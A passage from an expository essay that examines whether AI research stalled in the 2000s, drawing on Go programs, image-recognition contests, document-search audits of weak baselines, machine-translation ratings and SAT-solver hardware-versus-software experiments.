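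A typical chess program looks several moves ahead, scores each position it reaches with a formula and picks the move that leads to the best result against the opponent's best replies. This approach worked poorly in Go for more than thirty years. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a survey by some of the researchers who developed the later method, gives two main reasons. A Go player has about 200 possible moves each turn, compared with 37 in chess. And nobody had found a good formula for scoring a Go position. Counting pieces works well in chess, but the best formulas for Go were only about as accurate as a beginner's judgment.

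Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, does without the formula. The program judges a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting how many it wins. It keeps the results in a tree, in which each branch is a possible move, and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. *Descent.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the branches it has already explored and takes the move with the highest score each time, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
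2. *Roll-out.* It plays the rest of the game quickly, choosing moves for both sides partly at random.
3. *Update.* It adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed through in the descent.
4. *Growth.* It adds the first new position from the roll-out to the tree.

Choosing a move during the descent is difficult because a program that always took the move with the best record so far might never return to a good move that had lost its first few games by bad luck. A version of the method called UCT therefore gives a bonus to moves the program has rarely tried. The score of a move is W/n + C × √(ln N / n), where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, W is the number of wins that followed, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and C is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. Suppose C is 0.5 and there are two moves, one with 60 wins in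 100 games and the other with 5 wins in 10. The first scores 0.71 and the second scores 0.84, so the program tries the second next, although its record is worse. As the program tries a move more often, the bonus shrinks and the score depends mainly on the move's win rate.

MoGo, one of the first strong programs of this kind, played best with C set to zero. To avoid neglecting a move, it instead counted every simulated game in which the move appeared, whether first or later.

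Before 2006 the strongest programs ranked at 6 kyu on a popular Go server. A few years later a program named Zen held the rank of 4 dan there, nine ranks higher and in the top 5 percent of some 30,000 ranked players. Programs also began to beat professionals who gave them a head start of several handicap stones. In 2008 MoGo needed nine stones, the maximum, to beat a professional, and Crazy Stone beat Aoba Kaori with eight stones and then with seven. Zen beat her with six in 2010. On a smaller 9 by 9 board, Fuego defeated a top professional without a handicap in 2009.

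Some of this improvement came from hardware. MoGo ran on 800 processor cores of a Dutch supercomputer. But the older kind of search was hard to divide among many processors, so it would have gained less from the same machine. The new programs also used some human knowledge of Go, such as patterns from expert play that guided the random moves. Still, the main advance was a new method, which ended a long period of weak play within a few years.

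### Objects in photographs

For several years after 2004, many researchers tested object recognition on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. They trained each program on a fixed number of labelled examples of each kind, usually 15 or 30, and then tested whether it could name the object in new pictures. According to *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, a review from about 2006, the collection had become the de facto standard despite obvious limitations. Most pictures had little or no background clutter, and the objects tended to be centred and in a typical pose.

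Programs of the time mostly used local features, which are numerical descriptions of small patches of a picture, based on the directions of their edges. A 2005 method by Grauman and Darrell, in *Updated Pyramid Match Kernel results on the Caltech101 data set*, compared pictures by matching their sets of features and named 50 percent of objects correctly after training on 15 examples of each kind. Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce then beat the previous best score by dividing the picture into finer and finer regions and counting the features in each.

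The scores below are for 30 examples of each kind. They come from two copies of a table of published results, both titled *Table of results for Caltech 101 dataset*. Jarckry (2018) posted one, and the other is undated.

| Year | Objects named correctly | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 66.2% | A classifier trained on the most similar examples |
| 2007 | 67.6% | Feature counts in finer and finer regions |
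| 2009 | 84.3% | A weighted combination of several measures of similarity |
| 2013 | 86.5% | A neural network first trained on a much larger collection |
| 2014 | 91.4% | Another deep neural network |

The record rose steeply until 2009, then plateaued for about four years. In Jarckry's list, the next result to beat it came from a neural network in 2013.

Neither the rise nor the plateau is necessarily good evidence about vision. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) built a deliberately simple program that imitated only the first stage of visual processing in the brain. It outperformed leading systems on a standard test, even though it had no means of coping with changes in an object's position, size or angle. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach*, a later paper that reused the program, identifies the test as Caltech-101. A program could evidently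 score well by exploiting regularities in the test images, such as typical poses, without being able to recognise objects under ordinary conditions.

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes contest, held every year from 2006 to 2012, was harder. Its organisers took photographs from the website Flickr, and programs in the detection task had to draw a box around every object of twenty kinds, including cars, chairs, cats and dogs. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by more than half of the area the two covered together. Each program also ranked its boxes by confidence, and the organisers scored the ranking by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct boxes come first.

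Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, wrote that object detection performance had "plateaued in the last few years". They dated the slow period to 2010–2012 and said that teams had made small gains by combining systems and varying successful methods. The reference method throughout was the deformable part model, which looks for the outline of a whole object and for parts whose positions can vary slightly. A team led by its inventor, Pedro Felzenszwalb, was a joint winner in 2008 and 2009, and many later entrants built on code he and his colleagues had released.

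The plateau that Girshick and his co-authors described made their new method look better. The contest's organisers give a slightly more favourable picture of the same years. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues scored all entries from 2009 to 2012 on the same set of test images. The best detection score rose, though less clearly than the best score for recognising whether a picture contained an object. Some of that rise may have come from the increase in training pictures from 7,054 to 11,540. "Slow progress" is probably a better description than "plateau". Girshick's group was also describing only part of the period after 2003. Their paper refers to a "decade of progress" in visual recognition, based largely on two kinds of hand-designed feature.

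### The return of neural networks

In 2010 researchers started a much larger contest, using part of the ImageNet collection with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could give up to five labels for each picture, and it made an error only if none of them matched the official label. For a picture of an apple and a strawberry, a program could therefore answer both "apple" and "strawberry" without making an error, even if the official label was only "strawberry".

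| Year | Winner's error rate | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features and a trained classifier |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features and a trained classifier |
| 2012 | 16.4% | One large neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Several neural networks, averaged |
| 2014 | 6.7% | A deeper neural network |
| 2015 | 3.57% | A neural network |

The first five rows come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, and the last comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). For comparison, the better of two people who took the test had an error rate of 5.1 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

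The 2012 winner, now usually called AlexNet, came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. The runner-up had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so without AlexNet the record would not have improved in 2012. This is weak evidence about the older methods, however, because only four teams entered in 2011 and six in 2012.

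Other teams chose in advance which features of a picture the program would measure, and the program learned only how to combine them. AlexNet learned the features too, starting from the raw colour values of the pixels. It was a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns, then combines them layer by layer into larger ones. The Toronto team trained its 60 million adjustable numbers on graphics processors, chips designed for drawing images quickly. During training, the team randomly switched off some of the network's units so that it would not depend too much on any one of them.

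Girshick and colleagues write that researchers used convolutional networks heavily in the 1990s, but that the networks fell out of fashion as support vector machines, another kind of classifier, became popular. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Hinton and two other pioneers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who said that the mainstream of the field had "largely forsaken" such networks until 2012. The three were describing the triumph of their own approach, but the contest's entry lists support them, since no team entered a deep network in the first two years. Swaine's impression in 2007 that neural networks were gaining ground may have been right about AI in general, but it did not apply to the leading work on object recognition.

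AlexNet therefore owed much to improvements made while convolutional networks were out of favour, especially the growing supply of labelled pictures and faster graphics chips. Neither would have appeared in a chart of the networks' performance. Deep networks had already produced a large gain in speech recognition the year before.

Researchers at the contest's 2012 workshop argued about what the result meant, especially whether it would carry over to the PASCAL detection task. Girshick's group settled that question with a program that picked out about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object, stretched or squeezed each one to a standard size, and passed it through a network like AlexNet. A simple classifier for each kind of object then scored the network's output. PASCAL had too few pictures to train such a large network, so the group trained it on ImageNet first and then adjusted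 it on PASCAL.

On the contest's 2010 test, the program reached an average precision of 0.537, compared with 0.404 for the best earlier system. An older system that chose regions the same way but used hand-designed features had scored 0.351, so most of the gain came from the network. The scores for finding dogs and cats, Minsky's example, rose to 0.70 from 0.40 and 0.51 respectively, but the score for bottles hardly changed.

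### Whether 2012 broke the trend

People often describe AlexNet as a sudden leap. AI Impacts, a research group that studies long-run trends in AI, tested that description in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The study looked for a jump of more than ten years, meaning that the part of the gain beyond the trend would have taken more than ten years at the earlier rate of progress.

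The winning error rate fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and another drop of that size would have brought it to 23.4 percent in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4 percent was 7 points lower than that, or about three years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts did not expect the error rate to fall in a straight line, so it repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with one divided by the error rate. These gave four and six years, so all three results were well below ten years.

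This result deserves little weight. As AI Impacts says, the contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, so the earlier trend is a line through two points, and the second point depends on a contest with four teams. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0 percent instead of 25.8, the same calculation with logarithms would have given more than ten years. The study does show that the famous drop was not enormous compared with the previous year's gain, but it cannot establish whether object recognition had been speeding up or slowing down over the preceding decade.

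### What contests can and cannot measure

All of these scores bear on the claim that performance on particular tasks had flattened. They are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because systems such as Stanley and Zen each handled only one kind of task. Minsky had already granted that programs excelled at specialised jobs, so another such program would not have changed his mind. Torralba and Efros (2011) raised a similar concern about object recognition. They wrote that some image datasets had become "closed worlds unto themselves", and asked whether researchers competing for the best score had lost sight of the original purpose.

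Methods that work on problems their inventors did not build them for are better evidence of generality, and there were some by 2012. Monte Carlo tree search became the leading method in several other board games and came to dominate a competition in general game playing, where a program must play any game whose rules it is given. The features that networks learned from ImageNet improved results on Caltech-101 and PASCAL. Minsky's complaint that every new kind of problem needed a new program was becoming less true within board games and within vision, though moving from one to the other still required a new program.

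A sceptic could also object that contests attract attention to tasks that are already improving, so their results make a whole field look healthier than it is. The ImageNet contest partly supports this. It had 21 teams in its first three years combined, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014, after AlexNet had shown that large gains were possible. But the organisers of these tests chose difficult tasks. Face recognition programs missed 79 percent of true matches when testing began in 1993, no vehicle came near to finishing DARPA's first race, and programmers had struggled with Go for decades. And official testing of conversational speech recognition stopped while scores were still improving quickly.

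The objection is more convincing for tasks that had no contest. Minsky wanted a program that could answer the questions a four-year-old can answer, and none of these contests tested that. Rapid progress in face recognition, driving and Go disproves a general halt, but we can't use it to estimate the average rate of progress across AI, because nobody chose these tasks as a fair sample of what intelligence involves.

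## Surveys of published results in document search

The best evidence that part of AI research stalled in the 2000s comes from document search, the task of finding the texts in a large collection that answer a query. Researchers in this field, like speech researchers, used statistical methods and shared tests. A contest shows how good the best programs were on one occasion, whereas a survey of the literature can cover every score published on a test over many years, including the mediocre ones. In 2009 four researchers at the University of Melbourne published such a survey. They found that scores had apparently not improved over a decade in which papers kept reporting improvements.

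### How researchers score a search program

Most of the tests come from the Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by NIST. Each test collection consists of documents, queries and a list of the documents that are relevant to each query. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) reproduces a query from the 2004 evaluation. It has a title, "Black Bear Attacks", a sentence describing the information wanted and a paragraph explaining what would count as relevant. NIST's assessors, mostly retired intelligence analysts, read documents that the competing programs return and mark the relevant ones. The collection then stays fixed, unlike the recordings in NIST's yearly speech tests, so researchers can run the same test on a program written ten years later.

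The usual score is average precision, which the PASCAL contest also used for object detection. Suppose a collection contains three documents relevant to a query, and a program lists them at ranks 1, 3 and 5. Precision at each of these ranks is the share of documents listed up to that point that are relevant.

| Rank | Relevant? | Precision at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | No | |
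| 3 | Yes | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | No | |
| 5 | Yes | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Average precision is the mean of the three values, 0.76. If the collection held a fourth relevant document that the program missed, that document would count as zero and the score would drop to 0.57. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all the queries in a test. The scores below are mean average precision unless noted otherwise.

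People often disagree about which documents are relevant. Lin, Nogueira and Yates give 60 percent as a commonly cited figure for the overlap between two assessors' choices. A program's score can therefore change a lot with a different assessor, but the ranking of programs hardly changes. This makes the tests better for comparing new programs with old ones than for measuring how good either is.

### Ten years of published scores

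*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, examined papers from two leading conferences, one from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008. They found 108 papers with scores on TREC collections and plotted the baseline score and the new method's score for each paper by year. A typical paper reported an improvement over its baseline, but scores on the standard search tasks showed no upward trend over the decade. Many results from 2008 were below the median of the contest entries from ten years earlier.

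Only three of the papers reported a score above the best automatic entry in the original contest. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the best of many entries may have scored well partly by luck. But later researchers had a large advantage over the original contestants because they could study the answers.

Hardly anyone had noticed the lack of progress, partly because the scores were scattered. The survey covered 11 basic collections, but researchers had selected and combined parts of them to make 83 different tests. They also made little use of standard software. On one collection, from the 1998 contest, Armstrong and colleagues ran Terrier, a free search program first available in 2005. It scored 0.248, better than all but four of the results published since its release. (They used version 2.2, which may be later than 2005.)

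Published scores did keep rising on one task from the 2003 contest, "topic distillation", in which programs had to find the key web pages on a broad subject. This was a form of web search, which received most of the commercial effort. Search companies could also learn from records of what users typed and clicked, and academic researchers rarely had such records. Flat scores in the academic literature are therefore weak evidence about the search engines that people used.

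*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009), the full version of the survey, concluded that there was "little evidence of improvement" over the decade. Other researchers sometimes cited it as showing that there was none. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) went back to the graphs and found a problem with that reading, because the programs had not all received the same information. Some had received only the title of each query, and others had also received the description or the long paragraph. The line marking the best contest entry usually came from a program that had received all three, so many later programs were being compared with one that had more information.

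Kharazmi and colleagues then compared only the results for short queries. On every collection, more than one published result had beaten the best contest score for such queries, and on some collections most published results had. The same objection applies to the Terrier result, since Armstrong and colleagues gave Terrier the description as well as the title. So the best methods probably improved somewhat during the decade. The typical published method apparently did not, so that part of the original finding still holds.

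### Why the gains did not add up

It may seem impossible for a hundred papers to report real improvements while the scores stay flat. The explanation lies in the baselines, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose an ordinary search program scores 0.20 and the best contest entry scored 0.30. Three teams each add one idea to the ordinary program:

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 0.20 |
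| With related words added to the query | 0.24 |
| With different endings of a word treated as the same word | 0.23 |
| With a bonus when query words appear close together | 0.22 |
| With all three, if the gains added up | 0.29 |
| With all three, if they mostly help with the same documents | 0.25 |

Each team can publish a real, statistically significant gain. But if the three ideas mostly move the same relevant documents up the list, a program that uses all three gains much less than the sum of their separate gains. The best contest entry may already rank those documents highly, in which case adding any of the ideas wouldn't improve it. The best score then stays at 0.30, and the next team can again measure its gain from a starting score of 0.20.

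Researchers call gains additive if they remain when combined with other improvements. Armstrong and colleagues tested several standard techniques in one search program and found that the gains were additive on average, but not in every case. Kharazmi and colleagues had less encouraging results with newer techniques. They took 71 contest entries and applied methods for diversifying results, which try to make the top of the list cover different aspects of a query. The most successful method significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak entries, 29 of the 42 medium ones and 3 of the 10 strong ones, but it had the advantage of using the contest's official list of aspects for each query. Another method, which used a less exact list, improved 4 of the weak entries and made 8 of the 10 strong ones significantly worse.

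Kharazmi and colleagues also looked at seven papers from 2010 to 2012 that introduced or improved methods of this kind. None of them used a baseline that was strong by the same standard. The problem thus continued after the 2009 survey, even though that survey was already well known.

It is still unclear how often gains fail to add up. A 2017 study by Akcay and others, also about diversification, found that gains did add up once the researchers had tuned the programs' settings better. Perhaps some strong systems failed to benefit because nobody had adjusted the new method to suit them.

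### Whether search had reached its ceiling

Trotman and Keeler proposed a different reason for the flat scores in *Ad Hoc IR*, a two-page paper from 2011. They argued that there was little left to gain because programs already ranked documents about as well as people did. They dated the plateau from 1994, around the time researchers introduced a formula called BM25.

BM25 adds up a score for each query word that appears in a document. A word counts for more if few documents in the collection contain it and if it appears often in this document, though each repetition adds less than the one before. The formula also corrects for length, since a long document contains more words of every kind. BM25 cannot connect different words with the same meaning. Lin, Nogueira and Yates give the example of someone who searches for a "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote "star-crossed lovers".

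Trotman and Keeler used collections in which two people had judged some of the same documents. They treated the documents the second person judged relevant as a list of search results, put the list in 10,000 random orders, and scored each order against the first person's judgments. They used the average score as their estimate of human performance. BM25 often scored between the best and worst possible orders of the human list, and sometimes above the average.

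The evidence is thin. Three of the collections had only 24 queries judged by two assessors between them. On the 1995 TREC collection the second assessors did much better than BM25, which Trotman and Keeler attribute to a small and biased selection of documents. Another problem is that an assessor who marks documents as relevant or not has not ranked them. A program can beat a random ordering of that person's choices by putting the ones most likely to be relevant first, so average human performance in this experiment was not an upper limit for programs.

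Later work also suggests there was room to improve. Jimmy Lin, a search researcher at the University of Waterloo, tested BM25 combined with query expansion, an old technique in which the program takes extra words from the first documents it finds and searches again. The combination scored 0.302 on Robust04, the collection from TREC's 2004 Robust Track, when all queries shared the best single choice of settings, and 0.440 when each query had its own best settings. No real search program could choose its settings this way, because it would need to know in advance which documents were relevant. Still, much better rankings were possible even with old methods, given the right settings.

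### The survey of 109 papers

Lin published those figures in December 2018 as part of a complaint, *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*. Many researchers were by then using neural networks to rank documents, but Lin doubted that the networks helped without huge records of users' behaviour to learn from. Lin compared results from two new papers with those of an older method, carefully tuned BM25 with query expansion. The best network in one paper scored 0.2971 on Robust04, and the older method scored 0.2973. In the other paper, the network scored 0.272 and the older method 0.299. Lin suspected that researchers put less effort into tuning their baselines than their own methods because a better baseline makes the new method look less impressive.

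Two papers are only anecdotal evidence, so Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), with Lin as a co-author, repeated the 2009 exercise in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. They collected 109 papers, mostly from 2005 to 2018, that reported average precision on Robust04, a test collection of about 528,000 documents and 250 queries. Only six of the papers reported a score above 0.333, the best in the 2004 contest. The highest score, 0.369, came from a 2009 method for merging the rankings of several systems. In a third of the papers, the baseline scored below the median contest entry, and in almost a quarter, even the best result did. Some of the papers were about other matters, such as speed, rather than achieving a high score.

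Yang and colleagues also tested whether five published neural models could improve a strong baseline. The baseline, again BM25 with query expansion, scored 0.303. Four of the models made no significant difference. The fifth, DRMM, raised the score to 0.315. The original DRMM paper had reported an increase from 0.255 to 0.279, so the gain over the stronger baseline was about half as large. The test covered only one software package's versions of the models, trained on a small amount of data.

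In this survey, the record score on Robust04 rose between 2004 and 2009, then stood for about ten years while deep learning was transforming speech recognition and computer vision. These dates fit poorly with the story that AI stalled in the 2000s and neural networks revived it in 2012.

### What changed with BERT

In October 2018 Google researchers introduced BERT, a neural network that learns from large amounts of ordinary text before being trained for a particular task. In January 2019 Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho used it to rank short passages from web pages in answer to questions people had typed into a search engine. The measure was reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The best average score rose from 0.281 to 0.359 in less than a week.

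Lin withdrew the complaint a year later in *The neural hype, justified!* (2019), which Lin wrote "to publicly recant my heretical beliefs". According to a Japanese commentary (Keyaki, 2022), Lin accepted that BERT and related models had brought large and real improvements. Lin's change of mind was about neural networks and does not cast doubt on the earlier finding about weak baselines.

BERT did not break the Robust04 record at once. Yang, Zhang and Lin (2019), in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, reached 0.328, still below the best entry of 2004. A later BERT system called Birch matched the 2009 record. Then Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, beat it with T5, another language model trained in advance on large amounts of text. Their system worked in four steps:

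1. BM25 with query expansion picked 1,000 candidate documents for each query.
2. The system cut each document into overlapping passages of ten sentences.
3. T5 read the query and a passage together, and estimated the probability that the next word should be "true" rather than "false". Its training had taught it to use "true" for relevant passages.
4. Each document received the probability of its best passage, and the system sorted the documents by that number.

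| Year | System on Robust04 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Median contest entry, short queries | 0.258 |
| 2004 | Best contest entry | 0.333 |
| 2009 | Merged rankings from several systems | 0.369 |
| 2018 | Lin's tuned BM25 with query expansion | 0.299 |
| 2019 | The same method, slightly improved, with DRMM | 0.315 |
| 2019 | Early BERT system | 0.328 |
| 2019 | Birch | 0.369 |
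| 2020 | T5 | 0.384 |

Nogueira and colleagues trained T5 only on the web passages, not on Robust04, so it had not learned patterns specific to that test. Their first step scored 0.290 without T5. T5 raised this strong baseline by 0.094, far more than any of the five models gained in the 2019 experiment. The comparison with other systems slightly favors T5, because it used the sentence-long description of each query as well as the results of a search on the query's title.

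These scores are strong evidence against the idea that search had little room for improvement. Plain BM25 scored 0.253 in the same experiments, so the new system's score was about 50 percent higher. The method of ranking by matching words, rather than search as a whole, had probably come close to its limit. But the record rose by only 4 percent between 2009 and 2020, so someone who followed only the record would have seen very little of the change.

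Old tests can also hide progress. Assessors never judge most of the documents in a collection, and the usual scoring treats an unjudged document as irrelevant. A new program therefore gets no credit for finding relevant documents that the programs of 2004 missed. *mRobust04* (2022), which tested programs on translations of the collection into several languages, suggests that this happens. Among the first 20 results, a relative of T5 returned 6 percent fewer judged documents than BM25 did, and another neural system returned 20 percent fewer. The T5 relative was barely ahead of BM25 under the usual scoring, but clearly ahead when the scoring ignored unjudged documents. Unjudged documents are less likely to explain the flat scores before 2009, when most programs still matched words and would have found similar documents.

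Robust04 was still in use in 2025, when *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* included it in a comparison of language models. The paper's scores use a different measure, so they cannot be added to the table.

### Similar audits in other fields

Other fields also had weak baselines. In 2006 the statistician David Hand argued, in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, that simple programs for sorting cases into categories usually do almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that the remaining difference may disappear under real conditions.

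A later example comes from recommendation programs, which predict what a user will like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the results of only seven, and properly tuned simple methods often beat six of those. On one set of product ratings, recommending the most popular items to everybody worked better than a neural method meant to learn each user's tastes. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues found that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 reproducible neural methods.

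These recommendation papers date from the middle of the deep learning boom, so flat results in one literature do not show that AI as a whole has stalled. The weak baselines that Armstrong and colleagues found were also not unique to the 2000s. They can persist wherever researchers need to show an improvement to get published and reviewers don't insist on a comparison with the best earlier result.

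An audit cannot always establish whether a field has stalled. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers on making neural networks smaller by removing some of their connections. The papers used such different tests and measures that Blalock and colleagues could not determine how much the field had progressed in three decades.

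## Experiments that compare old and new systems directly

Researchers who still have the old systems, or their output, can compare them with new systems on the same test instead of reconciling scores from different papers. The comparison then does not depend on which baseline each paper chose or who judged the original contest. Such experiments are rare, partly because old software is hard to find and harder to run, but several cover the 2000s.

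### Translation in 2007 and 2012

Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel, two of the Melbourne researchers who had surveyed document search, also worked on a study of machine translation. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) tested how much the best systems had improved in five years. The yearly WMT translation contest could not be used to measure this, because its judges ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst, and a system could come first simply because its rivals were poor.

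Graham's team paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rate translations by the winning systems of 2007 and 2012. The workers rated the translations one at a time on a 100-point scale. For fluency, they marked how strongly they agreed that the text was fluent. For adequacy, they marked how well it expressed the meaning of a human translation. They never saw the original sentence, so they needed to know only one language.

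Some online workers click at random, so the team included in each batch of 100 translations 10 that it had damaged by moving two words or deleting a phrase. It discarded the ratings of anyone who did not reliably score the damaged versions lower than the originals. This removed 42 percent of the workers who rated fluency and 48 percent of those who rated adequacy, but left about 140,000 ratings. Each batch also contained exact repeats, and about 99 percent of the remaining workers gave the repeats much the same average score as before.

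The two contests used different texts, so the team had one up-to-date system translate both sets to compare how difficult they were. The system scored 5.9 points higher for fluency and 8.3 points higher for adequacy on the 2007 texts, which suggests that the 2012 texts were harder. The team added these differences to the winners' gains. Average fluency had risen by 4.5 points, from 53.5 to 58.0, or by 10.4 points after correction. Adequacy had risen by only 2.0 points, or by 10.3 after correction.

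| Languages | Fluency gain, uncorrected | Fluency gain, corrected | Adequacy gain, uncorrected | Adequacy gain, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 9.7 | 22.1 | 5.7 | 20.6 |
| German to English | 2.2 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 14.3 |
| French to English | 2.4 | 10.3 | −1.2 | 7.5 |
| Spanish to English | 0.0 | 9.2 | −3.3 | 7.8 |
| English to Spanish | 8.6 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 |
| English to French | 6.9 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
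| English to German | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Translation from Czech improved most, partly because it started from the lowest scores. The uncorrected scores for Spanish to English showed a plateau or even a decline.

Much therefore depends on the correction, which may be too large. On the 2007 Czech texts, the up-to-date system scored 52.3 on BLEU, an automatic measure based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, while the 2007 winner scored 25.1. On the 2012 texts, the same system was barely ahead of that year's winner, by 25.0 to 22.4. Translation from Czech may really have improved that much between the contests, but developers had had access to the 2007 texts for years, and a system trained on them would make them look easier than they were. The uncorrected averages still rose, so some improvement is likely even if the correction is wrong.

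The study covered only European languages. It measured total progress, so it could not separate the effect of better methods from the effects of faster computers and larger collections of translated text.

### Old solvers on new computers

Researchers in automated reasoning, a logic-based branch of AI, have separated the effects of software from those of hardware. They used the satisfiability problem, or SAT, as their test. A SAT solver receives a formula built from true-or-false variables, such as "(A or B) and (not A or not B)", and must find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist.

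*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. The old computer had a Pentium III processor from 1999, running at 467 megahertz. The new one, from 2019, had Intel Xeon processors running at up to 3 gigahertz. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
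|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, a new solver on the old computer solved 94 problems, and an old solver on the new computer solved 80. Counting every problem that at least one solver on a team solved, the teams tied at 124. Two decades of better software therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware, or slightly more.

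Fichte and colleagues also ran some solvers that were on neither team, whose results show roughly when the software improved. On the 2019 computer, a 2004 version of siege solved 93 problems and the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 178. No later solver in the experiment beat MiniSat by more than 17 problems. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came between 2004 and 2008, during the supposed stall.

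The choice of problems probably exaggerates the software gain. They came from contests in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used this set to tune their solvers, which the makers of Grasp and siege could not have done. Fichte and colleagues also avoided the largest modern problems because the old computer could not have run them, which would tend to understate the gain. They could choose only from old solvers that still work, and BerkMin, a successful solver of the period, no longer runs on a modern system.

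### Dividing a gain between hardware and software

An experiment with all four combinations of old and new makes it possible to divide the total gain into parts:

total gain = hardware gain × algorithmic gain × interaction

Algorithmic gain is the improvement from a new program on the same computer. The interaction is 1 if a new computer helps old and new programs by the same factor. The average results of the SAT experiment work as an example:

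| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 52.7 | 80.0 |
| New solvers | 93.7 | 191.0 |

Moving the old solvers from the old computer to the new one multiplied the number of solved problems by 1.52 (80.0/52.7). Replacing them with new solvers on the old computer multiplied it by 1.78 (93.7/52.7). If the combined gain were the product of these two, the new solvers on the new computer would have solved about 142 problems. They solved 191, so the interaction between hardware and software contributed a further factor of 1.34 (191/142).

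Because of this interaction, there is no single correct figure for software's share of the progress. On a logarithmic scale, new software accounts for 45 percent of the total gain when measured on the old computer and 68 percent when measured on the new one. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the 2019 computer but the worst of the new solvers on the 1999 computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that some modern solvers do badly on the old computer because their makers tuned them for modern chips. The interaction might have been even larger on a harder test, since the new solvers on the new computer solved almost every problem in this one.

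These factors count solved problems, and solving twice as many can take far more than twice the speed. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites speed gains for linear programming, which finds the best way to use limited resources when costs and limits are simple sums. By 2004, better algorithms had apparently made one class of these problems 3,300 times faster to solve, and better computers had made them 1,600 times faster. If the interaction was 1, the total speedup was about 5.3 million times, enough to cut two months of computing to one second. The starting year isn't clear, so these figures don't give a yearly rate.

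The same source found little further algorithmic gain between 2004 and 2011, so this is one of the clearer plateaus of the period. But mixed integer programming, a harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers, kept improving. One test compared successive versions of the program CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on 1,852 practical problems, apparently using a single computer. Grace reports that such programs roughly doubled in speed every year, but warns that people drew attention to the field because it had improved so much.

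### Six domains through the 2000s

Grace's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covered SAT, game playing (chess and Go), the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (which includes linear programming) and machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. If better hardware made a task 100 times faster, for example, better algorithms would have made it a further 10 to 100 times faster, which is a third to a half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

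The figure is less reliable than the time leap result. For many tasks, Grace had only the overall trend and subtracted a rough allowance for hardware, which leaves any interaction between hardware and methods unmeasured. The physics examples came from a document that argued for more funding for such simulations. Factoring records grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time behind them grew about ten-thousandfold, so Grace could not tell how much of the growth came from better methods.

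Grace also concluded that improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. The detailed records from the 2000s are bumpier:

- *SAT.* On problems that appeared in consecutive contests, the best solving times fell by 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011. The contest changed its computers in 2011, but Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference.
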